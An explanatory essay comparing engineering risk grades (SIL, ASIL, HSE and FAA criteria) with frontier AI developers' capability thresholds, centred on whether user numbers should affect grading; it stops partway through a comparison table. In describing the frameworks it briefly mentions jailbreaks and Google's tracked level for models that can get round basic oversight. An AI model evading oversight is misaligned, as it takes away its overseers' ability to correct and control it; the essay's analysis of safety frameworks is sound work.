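# Deployment scale and exposure in the risk grading of AI models

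## Two ways of grading danger: by risk and by capability

Risk grading sorts products, or parts of products, by how dangerous they are, so that the most dangerous get the strictest safeguards. Engineers grade car brakes, railway signals and chemical plants this way, and the grade depends partly on how often people are exposed to the danger. Companies that build the most advanced AI models also use graded levels, but base them on what a model can do. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon gets stronger safeguards than one that could not, and the number of people who use it generally doesn't affect its level.

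### Hazard, risk and exposure

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines hazard, risk and safety in the vocabulary of its main safety standard, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2011). A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A hazard exists whether or not anyone is near it, but a dangerous event hurts people only if they are within its reach and cannot escape. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. How much risk is tolerable depends on the setting and on society's current values.

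A car might have a fault in its braking software that occasionally makes the brakes fail in a hard stop on a wet road. The fault is the hazard. The severity is how badly people get hurt when the brakes fail, and here someone could die. Each such stop is a demand, an occasion when a safety function (the brakes) has to work to prevent harm. To use invented numbers, if the driver makes two such stops a year (the demand rate) and the brakes fail in one of every 10,000 (the failure per demand), the driver can expect one brake failure in 5,000 years of driving.

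Exposure is how often, or for what share of its use, a single car is in conditions where the hazard could lead to harm. If this driver spends a twentieth of their time on the road in the wet, the exposure is 5%. It falls if the driver moves to a desert and rises if they move to a rainy city such as Bergen.

If a million cars have the same fault, the severity and exposure are unchanged for each driver, who would still go 5,000 years on average before the brakes fail. But across all the cars, the brakes now fail about 200 times a year. The difference is the deployment scale, which for a car is the number on the road and for an AI model is the number of users and the total volume of use.

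Exposure describes how much one person uses something, while deployment scale describes its use across the whole population. The two are easy to confuse because both concern the amount of use, and a rise in either produces more accidents. A manufacturer who tells each buyer that the risk is tiny and a road safety agency alarmed by 200 failures a year can both be right about this car, because the manufacturer is considering the risk to one buyer and the agency is counting failures across the population. The definition of risk does not specify which of these to use.

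### Grading by risk: SIL and ASIL

The engineering grades come from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. A guide by IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get too hot is functional safety. Better insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because it works without responding to an input.

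IEC 61508 is the general standard for this work. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. The guide, which dates from 2004, lists examples including emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signalling, the dose control of radiotherapy machines and decision-support software whose errors could affect safety. The current edition of the standard dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* says the next is due in early 2027. Much of the standard's influence now comes through versions for particular sectors, such as process plants, machinery and cars.

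The grade in IEC 61508 is the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the motor and applies a brake. Engineers first decide what the interlock must do, which is to stop the blade within one second once the cover is open by 5 mm. Then they decide how reliable it must be, based on how severe the injury could be (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often someone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). More severe injury or more frequent lifting requires a more reliable interlock. The interlock in the guide's example needs SIL 2.

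The SIL applies to the interlock that protects people, not to the blade. The same blade can require interlocks with different SILs in two factories if one crew cleans it every hour and the other every month. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes a SIL as a measure of performance in terms of the probability of failure on demand, which was set at one in 10,000 in the brake example.

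ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic safety systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes the nominal performance of these systems, so a system that works as designed, but whose design is not good enough for the road, falls under other standards.

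The automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, runs from A to D, with D the most stringent, and determines which requirements and safety measures a manufacturer must apply to a part of the car. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a safety integrity level (SIL) has one dimension, the probability of failure, while an ASIL has three: severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is how likely the people involved, whether the driver, passengers or bystanders, are to avoid the harm once the hazard appears.

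The definition of exposure in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the standard, is worth reading closely. Exposure is the state of being in an operational situation that can be hazardous if it coincides with the failure under analysis. An operational situation is something one vehicle is in, like a wet road or a motorway at night. The number of vehicles sold has no place in the definition. So the faulty brakes get the same ASIL in a prototype as in a model that sells a million, even though ASIL grading takes frequency seriously and has a parameter devoted to it. (How the two standards turn demand rates and exposure classes into grades is the subject of the next section.)

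### Grading by capability: thresholds and tiers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of its day. That generality poses a problem for safety engineers. Unlike a brake, which has one job, the same model can help a person draft a letter, check a drug dose or look for security holes in a company's network, and no designer has a full list of the situations in which it will operate.

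Frontier AI developers have mostly graded danger by capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of these developers, describes capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as abilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risks to society unless those risks are mitigated. Its example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with such thresholds. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), reaching a threshold in any of the three frameworks triggers stronger security and deployment controls. A capability tier is a level in such a framework, assigned by the thresholds a model has reached.

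The framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is a simple example of the mechanism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the relevant passages. G42 has one threshold for biological threats and one for offensive cybersecurity. It commits to having level 2 of its deployment measures and level 2 of its security measures in place before a model reaches either threshold. The deployment measures guard against misuse, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company has to define a further one with stricter levels attached.

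Experts only partly agree on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most participants thought that a company should disclose the crossing publicly and inform the key stakeholders, but the experts did not agree on which other measures companies should take. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" for the ability alone, while others include the safeguards it calls for. Here the term means the ability alone, which triggers the safeguards.

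### What could happen, and how often

A hazard grade is based on the harm something could do, while a risk grade is based on how often it does that harm and how severe the harm is. Faulty brakes could kill someone, so they would get the same hazard grade in a taxi as in a car that leaves the garage once a year. Their risk grade would be higher in the taxi because it is driven far more often.

A capability tier is close to a hazard grade. Companies choose their thresholds with severe harms in mind, but the tier contains no estimate of how often the harm will occur. The Frontier Model Forum therefore calls capability an indirect proxy for risk. It considers an alternative, the risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators have such limits, for instance on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long flight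 records and understand how aircraft fail. For frontier models, the records are short, some failures may be of kinds nobody has seen, and the harm depends on what people and institutions do with the output. The forum concludes that capability is a workable compromise because developers can test for an ability even when they cannot quantify the risk. It also concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after deployment.

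Another reason for the difference is where the harm comes from. Functional safety developed around equipment that breaks. IEC's guide to the first edition of IEC 61508 states that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a safety system. Capability thresholds deal largely with models that work properly for someone with bad intentions. How often a hazard arises in ordinary use is good evidence about the risk from a brake, but much weaker evidence about the risk from a person who deliberately seeks out the hazard.

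The two methods can be combined. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) derives capability thresholds for biological and cyber misuse from estimates of expected harm, which take into account the conditions under which a company releases the model. For the automation of AI research, it uses the observed rate of AI progress instead.

Researchers have also compared the two kinds of grade directly. Khlaaf complained in 2023 that people in AI had done little to adapt the general techniques of system safety engineering. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, called the companies' levels a "potential analogue" of SILs, citing Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as examples. The comparison has some merit, since a higher level means stricter requirements in both kinds of scheme.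 Feakins and colleagues think research on equivalents of SIL and ASIL for frontier AI could be impactful, but they note that engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

But the similarity is in what the levels do once assigned, not in how they are assigned. Feakins and colleagues themselves say that engineers assign a SIL through a risk assessment, usually backed by an industry standard. Companies assign a capability tier by testing what the model can do against thresholds that each company writes for itself. A SIL also comes with a target for how rarely the protection may fail, whereas G42 describes its upper deployment levels in words, as "advanced" and "maximum" safeguards. The comparison also leaves out exposure, where the two methods differ most.

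### A thousand users and a billion

Suppose one copy of a model has a thousand users and an identical copy has a billion, and both groups use it for the same sorts of things. Once a year, each user asks a question to which a wrong answer could cause serious injury, perhaps about the dose of a medicine, and the model gets one in 100,000 of these questions dangerously wrong. (These numbers are invented too.) On average, the first copy then gives one dangerous answer a century, and the second gives 10,000 a year.

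The two copies have the same capability tier because they have the same abilities. An ASIL applied to AI unchanged would also give them the same grade, because severity, exposure and controllability are equal for every user of both copies. So a company could adopt the carmakers' whole method, including exposure, and the grade would still not reflect the 10,000.

A defender of the tiers can reply that they are meant to address the rare user who wants a pathogen, not to count wrong doses, and that one such user among a thousand might be enough to cause serious harm. This is a serious reply, but it leaves wrong doses for others to address. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted several types of threshold based on different measures, including deployment context, and thought that some thresholds should depend on more than the model itself.

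Two identical models, one with a thousand users and one with a billion, receive the same tier. Is that a fault?

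## How SIL and ASIL grades depend on demand rate and exposure

Decades ago, engineers settled whether a risk grade should depend on the number of units in use, but they answered differently for cars and airliners. An ASIL does not depend on how many cars carry a part. For airliners, the rarest class covers failures that nobody expects on any aircraft of the type, however many are built. The arithmetic behind the grades makes this difference easier to judge, and it is simplest for the SIL.

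### Demand rate and the SIL

A hazardous event happens when a demand arises and the safety function fails to meet it. The rate of hazardous events is therefore a simple product:

h = d × PFD

Here h is the number of hazardous events a year, d is the demand rate, and PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces IEC's explanation of how to use the formula. The designer decides what hazard rate h is tolerable, estimates the demand rate d, and divides h by d to get the highest PFD the function may have.

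In an invented example, the operator of a pressure vessel with an automatic relief valve can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. If the pressure reaches the danger point once a century, the valve can fail at most once in 200 demands. If that happens once a decade, the limit is one failure in 2,000 demands, and if it happens every year, one in 20,000. IEC 61508 converts these probabilities into grades using the following bands.

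| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

So the valve needs SIL 2 at one demand a century, SIL 3 at one a decade and SIL 4 at one a year. Each tenfold rise in the demand rate raises the grade by one, even though the vessel and the damage a burst would do stay the same.

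The formula assumes that the cause of the demand does not also impair the safety function. If a power cut both stops the cooling and disables the valve, the true hazard rate is higher than the formula gives. The formula also treats a demand as momentary, but a fire pump has to start and then keep running. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, therefore adds a term for the length of the fire. In its example, the pump fails to start in 2% of fires and has a further 3% chance of breaking down during the three hours a fire lasts. With one fire every 20 years, the pump fails to put out a fire about once in 400 years.

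### More than one demand a year

The left-hand column of bands applies up to one demand a year. Above that, IEC 61508 puts the function in high-demand mode and grades it by its failure rate per hour. Functions that operate continuously use the same hourly column. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that safety functions mostly have low demand in process plants, high or continuous demand in machinery, and continuous demand in railway signals.

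Lundteigen and Rausand also ask their students why the border between low and high demand lies at once a year. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* answers most of this question. The low-demand and high-demand columns give the same result at one demand per 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year. At that rate, a function that fails in one demand out of ten produces a hazardous event every 100,000 hours. The 1-in-10 failure probability is the upper limit of SIL 1 in the low-demand column, and one hazardous event per 100,000 hours is the upper limit in the high-demand column.

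The second column is needed because multiplying the demand rate by the probability that the function is out of order gives wrong results when demands are frequent. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the example of a function that fails once in 25 years and that staff test once a year. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year, so the function is out of order 2% of the time. With one demand a decade, the multiplication gives one hazardous event in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, it gives two hazardous events a year, which is absurd for a function that fails only once in 25 years.

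King's correction, for a function with a single channel, is

H = λ (1 − e^(−DT/2))

where H is the hazardous event frequency, λ is the rate at which the function breaks, D is the demand rate and T is the time between tests. When demands are rare, H is close to the simple product. As D grows, H levels off at λ, because a demand now follows almost every breakdown and further demands add nothing. In King's example, H is about once in 64 years at one demand a year and about once in 25 years at ten. It stays there at 100.

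The pressure vessel's grade also levels off. Its tolerable rate of 5 in 100,000 a year is about 6 in a billion per hour. That is SIL 4 in the right-hand column, whether demands come twice a year or twice a day.

Using the wrong column can produce the wrong grade. King describes an oil and gas project in which a safety function protected a drum from excess pressure. The operations team expected about 22 demands a year, and the target was one explosion in a million years. Because of later safeguards and circumstances, only one in 50,000 failures of the function would lead to an explosion. The target therefore allowed the function to fail once in 20 years, which corresponds to SIL 1. The low-demand formula would have required SIL 2, which would have cost more to design, install and maintain.

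Engineers do not fully agree on how to treat such cases. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) point out in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, permits either measure in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing. In their example, also a drum of this kind, the required grade depends on the measure and on how often the pressure rises. The failure-per-demand measure requires SIL 2 at 2 demands a year and SIL 3 at 20, while the hourly measure allows one failure in 100 years at every demand rate, which is SIL 1.

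The levelling off depends on a broken part staying broken until someone finds and repairs it. But an AI model that gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 100,000 may answer the next question correctly and err again later, so the number of dangerous answers keeps growing with the number of questions. For failures of this kind, multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure per demand gives a better estimate of how often they occur, even at very high demand rates.

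### The risk graph

Often nobody has good figures for h or d. For such cases, IEC 61508 offers the risk graph, a qualitative decision tree with four questions. For the machine with the rotating blade, an engineer would ask how bad the injury could be, how much of the time someone is in the danger zone, whether that person could pull back in time, and how likely the unwanted event would be without the safety function. Each answer selects a branch, and the end of the path gives a SIL.

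Exposure means presence in the danger zone, and it works in the formula as the demand rate does. Analog Devices says automotive engineers who determine ASILs will recognize this way of looking at the hazardous event rate, through occurrence, exposure and avoidability.

The number of people can affect the answer to the risk graph's first question, because several deaths count as a worse consequence than one. But only the people whom a single accident could harm are counted. If a factory owner buys a second machine of the same kind, its interlock gets the same SIL as the first, and the SIL stays the same if the manufacturer sells 10,000 of them.

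### Severity, exposure and controllability

To assign an ASIL, an engineer classifies a hazardous event, meaning a particular malfunction in a particular driving situation, by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Only injuries to people count. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard does not cover damage to property, including the car itself. The classes and their ISO 26262 guide values are roughly as follows.

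| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), by time | Exposure (E), by frequency | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | No figure | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can avoid harm |
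| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | 1% to 10% of operating time | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | On almost every drive | – |

A table in the standard converts each combination of classes into a grade, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any class is 0, the event needs no ASIL. Electronic Design works through a case with S3, E3 and C2, which add up to 8, and the standard's table gives ASIL B.

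Adding the class numbers works because the classes are steps on a logarithmic scale, so addition amounts to multiplying rough probabilities. According to Electronic Design, the standard describes each step in exposure and controllability as an order of magnitude. The standard does not specify whether that means a factor of two or ten, but its examples suggest ten. With the worst severity and controllability, S3 and C3, exposure alone decides the grade: E1 gives ASIL A, E2 gives B, E3 gives C and E4 gives D.

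A fault that suddenly locks a wheel on a wet road could kill someone, and most drivers would be unable to control the car. If drivers spend 5% of their driving time on wet roads, exposure is E3 and the grade is ASIL C. The same fault would be graded ASIL B in a desert, where the share is under 1%, and ASIL D in Bergen, where it is well over 10%.

Exposure is measured by duration or frequency, depending on how a fault leads to harm. The locked wheel does harm as soon as it occurs, so its exposure is the share of time spent on wet roads. The faulty brakes described earlier do no harm until the driver has to stop hard in the wet, so their exposure is the number of such stops. Two a year is E2, which gives ASIL B in this case.

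*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) matches exposure by frequency to the low-demand mode of IEC 61508, and exposure by time to its continuous mode. The framework guided the development of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For brief situations, such as another car cutting in, the injury rate is the product of four factors: how often the situation arises, how often the system reacts wrongly, how often a wrong reaction leads to a collision, and how often a collision injures someone. Exposure, controllability and severity are coarse versions of the first, third and fourth factors.

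In an invented example, a car cuts in once every 100 hours, a failure to react causes a collision half the time, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. A system that never reacted would then cause one severe injury every 2,000 hours. If the designers allow one severe injury from cut-ins every 100 million hours, the system may fail to react to at most one cut-in in 50,000. This is the same division as h / d. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses it for pedestrians, dividing the average time between encounters by the required average time between accidents. However, an automated car that chooses its own speed and route also influences how many pedestrians it meets.

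As Werling and colleagues note, ISO 26262 uses tables to turn classes into an ASIL, without calculating the failure rate that the grade permits. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes the standard's risk assessment as implicit. Unlike a SIL, an ASIL therefore cannot be converted back into a hazard rate, so nobody can use the number of cars with an ASIL D part to calculate how many deaths the grade accepts.

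Assigning the classes also takes much judgement. Electronic Design observes that exposure to black ice on a bridge differs between Florida and Manitoba, and asks which drivers count towards the 90% in C2. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and sample results to make classification more consistent, but only for collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

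### How finer situations lower the grade

The engineer also decides how to describe the situation, which can change the grade. The earlier example of a fault that locks a wheel on a wet road had an exposure of 5% and a grade of ASIL C. An engineer could replace "wet road" with ten narrower situations, such as a wet motorway by day, a wet motorway at night and a wet country road with a trailer. If each takes up 0.5% of driving time, each has exposure E2 and the grade drops to ASIL B. Still narrower situations would lower it to ASIL A, even though the driver spends as much time on wet roads as before and the wheel is just as likely to lock.

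Clause 6.4.2.7 of ISO 26262-3:2018, in the section on situation analysis and hazard identification, requires engineers to make sure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not inappropriately lower the ASIL. A detailed list is useful because severity and controllability are easier to judge for a specific scene than for "driving". Engineers can keep that detail without lowering the ASIL inappropriately by grouping similar situations before rating their exposure.

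But some conditions do belong in the description. Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014), in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*, argue that an accident typically requires several circumstances at once, and that the standard's sample tables, which list them singly, can lead to exposure estimates that are too high or too low. If a fault is dangerous only on a wet bend with oncoming traffic, the right measure of exposure is the share of time a car spends in all three conditions together.

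An engineer can test whether a condition narrows the exposure by asking what would happen without it. If the fault would then be harmless, the condition does narrow the exposure, and the engineer can count it when grading. If the fault would be just as dangerous, the engineer has only divided one exposure into pieces and should add them up again. For example, the locked wheel on a wet road is as dangerous by day as by night, so the two should be counted together. The test requires a good understanding of how the harm occurs. Engineers usually have that for a wheel, but it would be harder to get for a chatbot, whose uses anyone can subdivide almost without end.

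### Why the number of cars does not count

Clause 6.4.3.6 of ISO 26262-3:2018 forbids engineers to consider how many vehicles are equipped with the item (the system under analysis, such as the brakes) when they estimate exposure. They have to assume that every vehicle has it. A fault in an optional extra is as dangerous to the customers who order it as it would be if everyone had it, so engineers can't argue that exposure is low because few customers order the extra.

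The rule therefore protects buyers of rare equipment, which makes sense. It has the opposite effect for common equipment, because a manufacturer that fits the same part to ten million cars has no reason to grade it more strictly. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked mainly on cars, wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024) that ISO 26262 judges whether an event is improbable by how likely it is to happen to a single vehicle, not to the whole fleet.

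Engineers who test automated cars count in the same way. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) expresses exposure as how often a typical vehicle encounters a situation, such as once an hour, or how much of its driving time the situation takes up, such as 1%. Werling and colleagues compare their system with human drivers by injuries per hour of driving. If BMW sells twice as many cars, the hours and the injuries both double and the rate stays the same.

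ISO 26262 explicitly leaves production volume out of its exposure classes, which is a little odd because volume varies most in the car industry. Electronic Design associates IEC 61508 with expensive systems built in small numbers, such as nuclear power plants and drilling platforms, and ISO 26262 with cheaper systems built in very large numbers. If exposure classes did count volume, the difference between a thousand cars and a billion would be six factors of ten, twice the distance from E1 to E4.

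### Individual and societal risk

Other branches of safety engineering do count people. They distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person will come to harm, from societal risk, the risk of harm to a population. *Concepts and Requirements* gives a measure of each. Individual risk per annum is the probability that a given hazard or activity kills an individual in a year. Potential loss of life is the expected number of deaths a year from a whole activity, such as rail transport in Norway.

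If one in 100 failures of the faulty brakes kills someone, each driver has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing or suffering a death each year. With a million cars on the road, the potential loss of life is two deaths a year. With ten million cars it would be 20, although each driver's risk would stay the same.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has set out how it weighs individual and societal risk. This work began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE state how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable for individuals and for society as a whole. HSE extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that, according to this document, proper regulation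 has to address both the risk to individuals and the concerns a hazard raises in society.

HSE describes several criteria that regulators use. Under the equity criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so no individual may face a risk above a fixed limit, whatever the benefits to others. HSE's own limits are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The ASIL rule on fleet size is similar, since it gives the same protection to every driver of every model. By the equity criterion, the risk from the faulty brakes is well within the limit.

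A utility criterion, which compares the benefits of a safety measure with its costs, leads to a different answer. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for this purpose. At that value, repairing the brakes of one car would be worth about £2 a year, and repairing those of a million cars would be worth about £2 million a year. The manufacturer should therefore pay a hypothetical £500,000 to write corrected software for the million cars. Fleet size matters most when a repair, such as a software fix, has a large fixed cost but costs little to copy to each additional unit.

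HSE also regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Engineers often show this kind of risk as a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents with at least N deaths against N. The slide deck *individual vs societal risk* shows one for a chemical site in Sandbach, in north-west England. The curve ends at 4,228 deaths, with a frequency of about 1 in 40 million a year. HSE's limit is a single point on such a graph. According to the slides, judging societal risk is more problematic and subjective than judging individual risk. The limits still matter in practice, because HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards, lists the 2001 document among its high-level principles.

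On an F-N curve, the brake accidents would appear only at the far left, because each kills one or two people. Even a hundred such accidents a year would not raise the curve at 50 deaths, where HSE sets its limit. The potential loss of life, however, includes all of those deaths. "Societal risk" can therefore mean either the chance of one great disaster or the total harm from many small accidents, and a rule that limits one may not limit the other.

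Public concern does not follow either total closely. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The historical death rate for such activities was low, and HSE notes that regulators normally reserve licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers of people. But public consultation confirmed that people wanted stricter control, and licensing for adventure activity providers came into force in 1996.

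### One in a billion flight hours

The definitions of aviation's safety classes include fleet size. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the probability of a failure in words and in figures.

| Term | How often engineers expect the failure | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | At least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Minor |
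| Remote | Several times in the total life of a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | Major, possibly with injuries |
| Extremely remote | A few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| Extremely improbable | Never in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic, with multiple deaths |

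The FAA regulation *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made these requirements more consistent across an airliner's systems. The figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, is much older and comes from the certification of Concorde. The FAA recounts how it was derived.

In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. It estimated that roughly 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems, or one in 10 million hours for all such failures. Checking that the rates of all possible failures added up to less than this was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion flight hours.

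None of these steps involves the number of aircraft, but the result had to fit the idea that a catastrophic failure should virtually never occur. Replying to Koopman in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Peter Ladkin (2024) quoted a check of this from a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. Lloyd and Tye imagine 100 aircraft of one type that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 300,000 hours. At one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours, the fleet would have one in about 33 years, which they considered close to "virtually never".

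Fleets have grown since then. Ladkin reports 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and more than 11,000 Boeing 737s delivered, though some of the 737s have been retired. At the permitted rate, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying the same hours would have three catastrophic failures a year. A single kind of failure with a rate of exactly one in a billion hours would occur about once if those aircraft flew for 30 years. That no longer fits the FAA's wording, under which such a failure should never occur in the life of all aircraft of the type. Koopman thinks the one-in-a-billion figure might be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is never to have such a failure on any aircraft of one type.

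The FAA has kept the figure because experience in service has been acceptable. It warns engineers that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Real aircraft can therefore be much safer than the permitted rate implies, and fleets have grown without the number of accidents predicted by multiplying that rate by fleet size.

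Koopman finds it difficult to compare self-driving cars with aviation. There could be far more cars than aircraft, used for far more hours, but a catastrophic car accident typically involves one or two people, while an airliner carries 100 to 200. A safety target that suits a fleet also has to change as the fleet grows, unless other safeguards make up the difference. The number of airliners of a popular type took decades to grow a hundredfold, but the number of people using a piece of software can grow by that factor much faster.

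## What the AI companies' capability tiers count

The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks don't assign tiers by number of users, so a model can reach the top tier or stay below every threshold whether it has a billion users or none outside the company. But a few thresholds depend partly on how people use a model, and the size of a deployment can affect which safeguards a company chooses.

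### What triggers a tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well.

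OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the help with what the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. The threshold does not depend on how many novices have access to the model.

The tests are meant to find the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that hardly ever refuses. It starts with automated tests and can add slower studies, such as biology lab experiments. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership.

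Such tests don't estimate the demand rate, which is how often users ask for dangerous help. They also don't measure the failure per demand, which is how often the released model would provide that help when asked, because the test version has almost no refusals left. OpenAI assesses refusals separately, as one of the safeguards.

OpenAI restricted work with its model Astra over a possible Critical rating before the model had any public users. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The company began pausing work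 with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra was its first Critical model.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the revision should better reflect what future models can do and the environments in which they operate.

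Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff work out the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define each level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels, which also depend on ability but cover harm that is significant rather than severe. Of the two so far, one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the other covers models that can understand their own situation and get round basic oversight.

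Google defines its critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks in terms closer to risk than OpenAI does. A model reaches them if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on the probability of an attack, which presumably rises with the number of would-be attackers who have access to the model. But Google gives no figure for the expected harm, and it assesses models mainly by testing them against particular threat scenarios.

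Anthropic no longer sorts future models into numbered levels. According to the history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version, from September 2023, applied the term "AI Safety Levels" to both models and safeguards. From October 2024 the term covered only safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic noted that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. It had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now uses the levels, which Feakins and colleagues compared with SILs, only to describe protections it already has.

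The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic gives its own plans and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, usually that a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

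The table compares the companies' main thresholds.

| Danger | OpenAI: High threshold | Google: critical or tracked level | Anthropic: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
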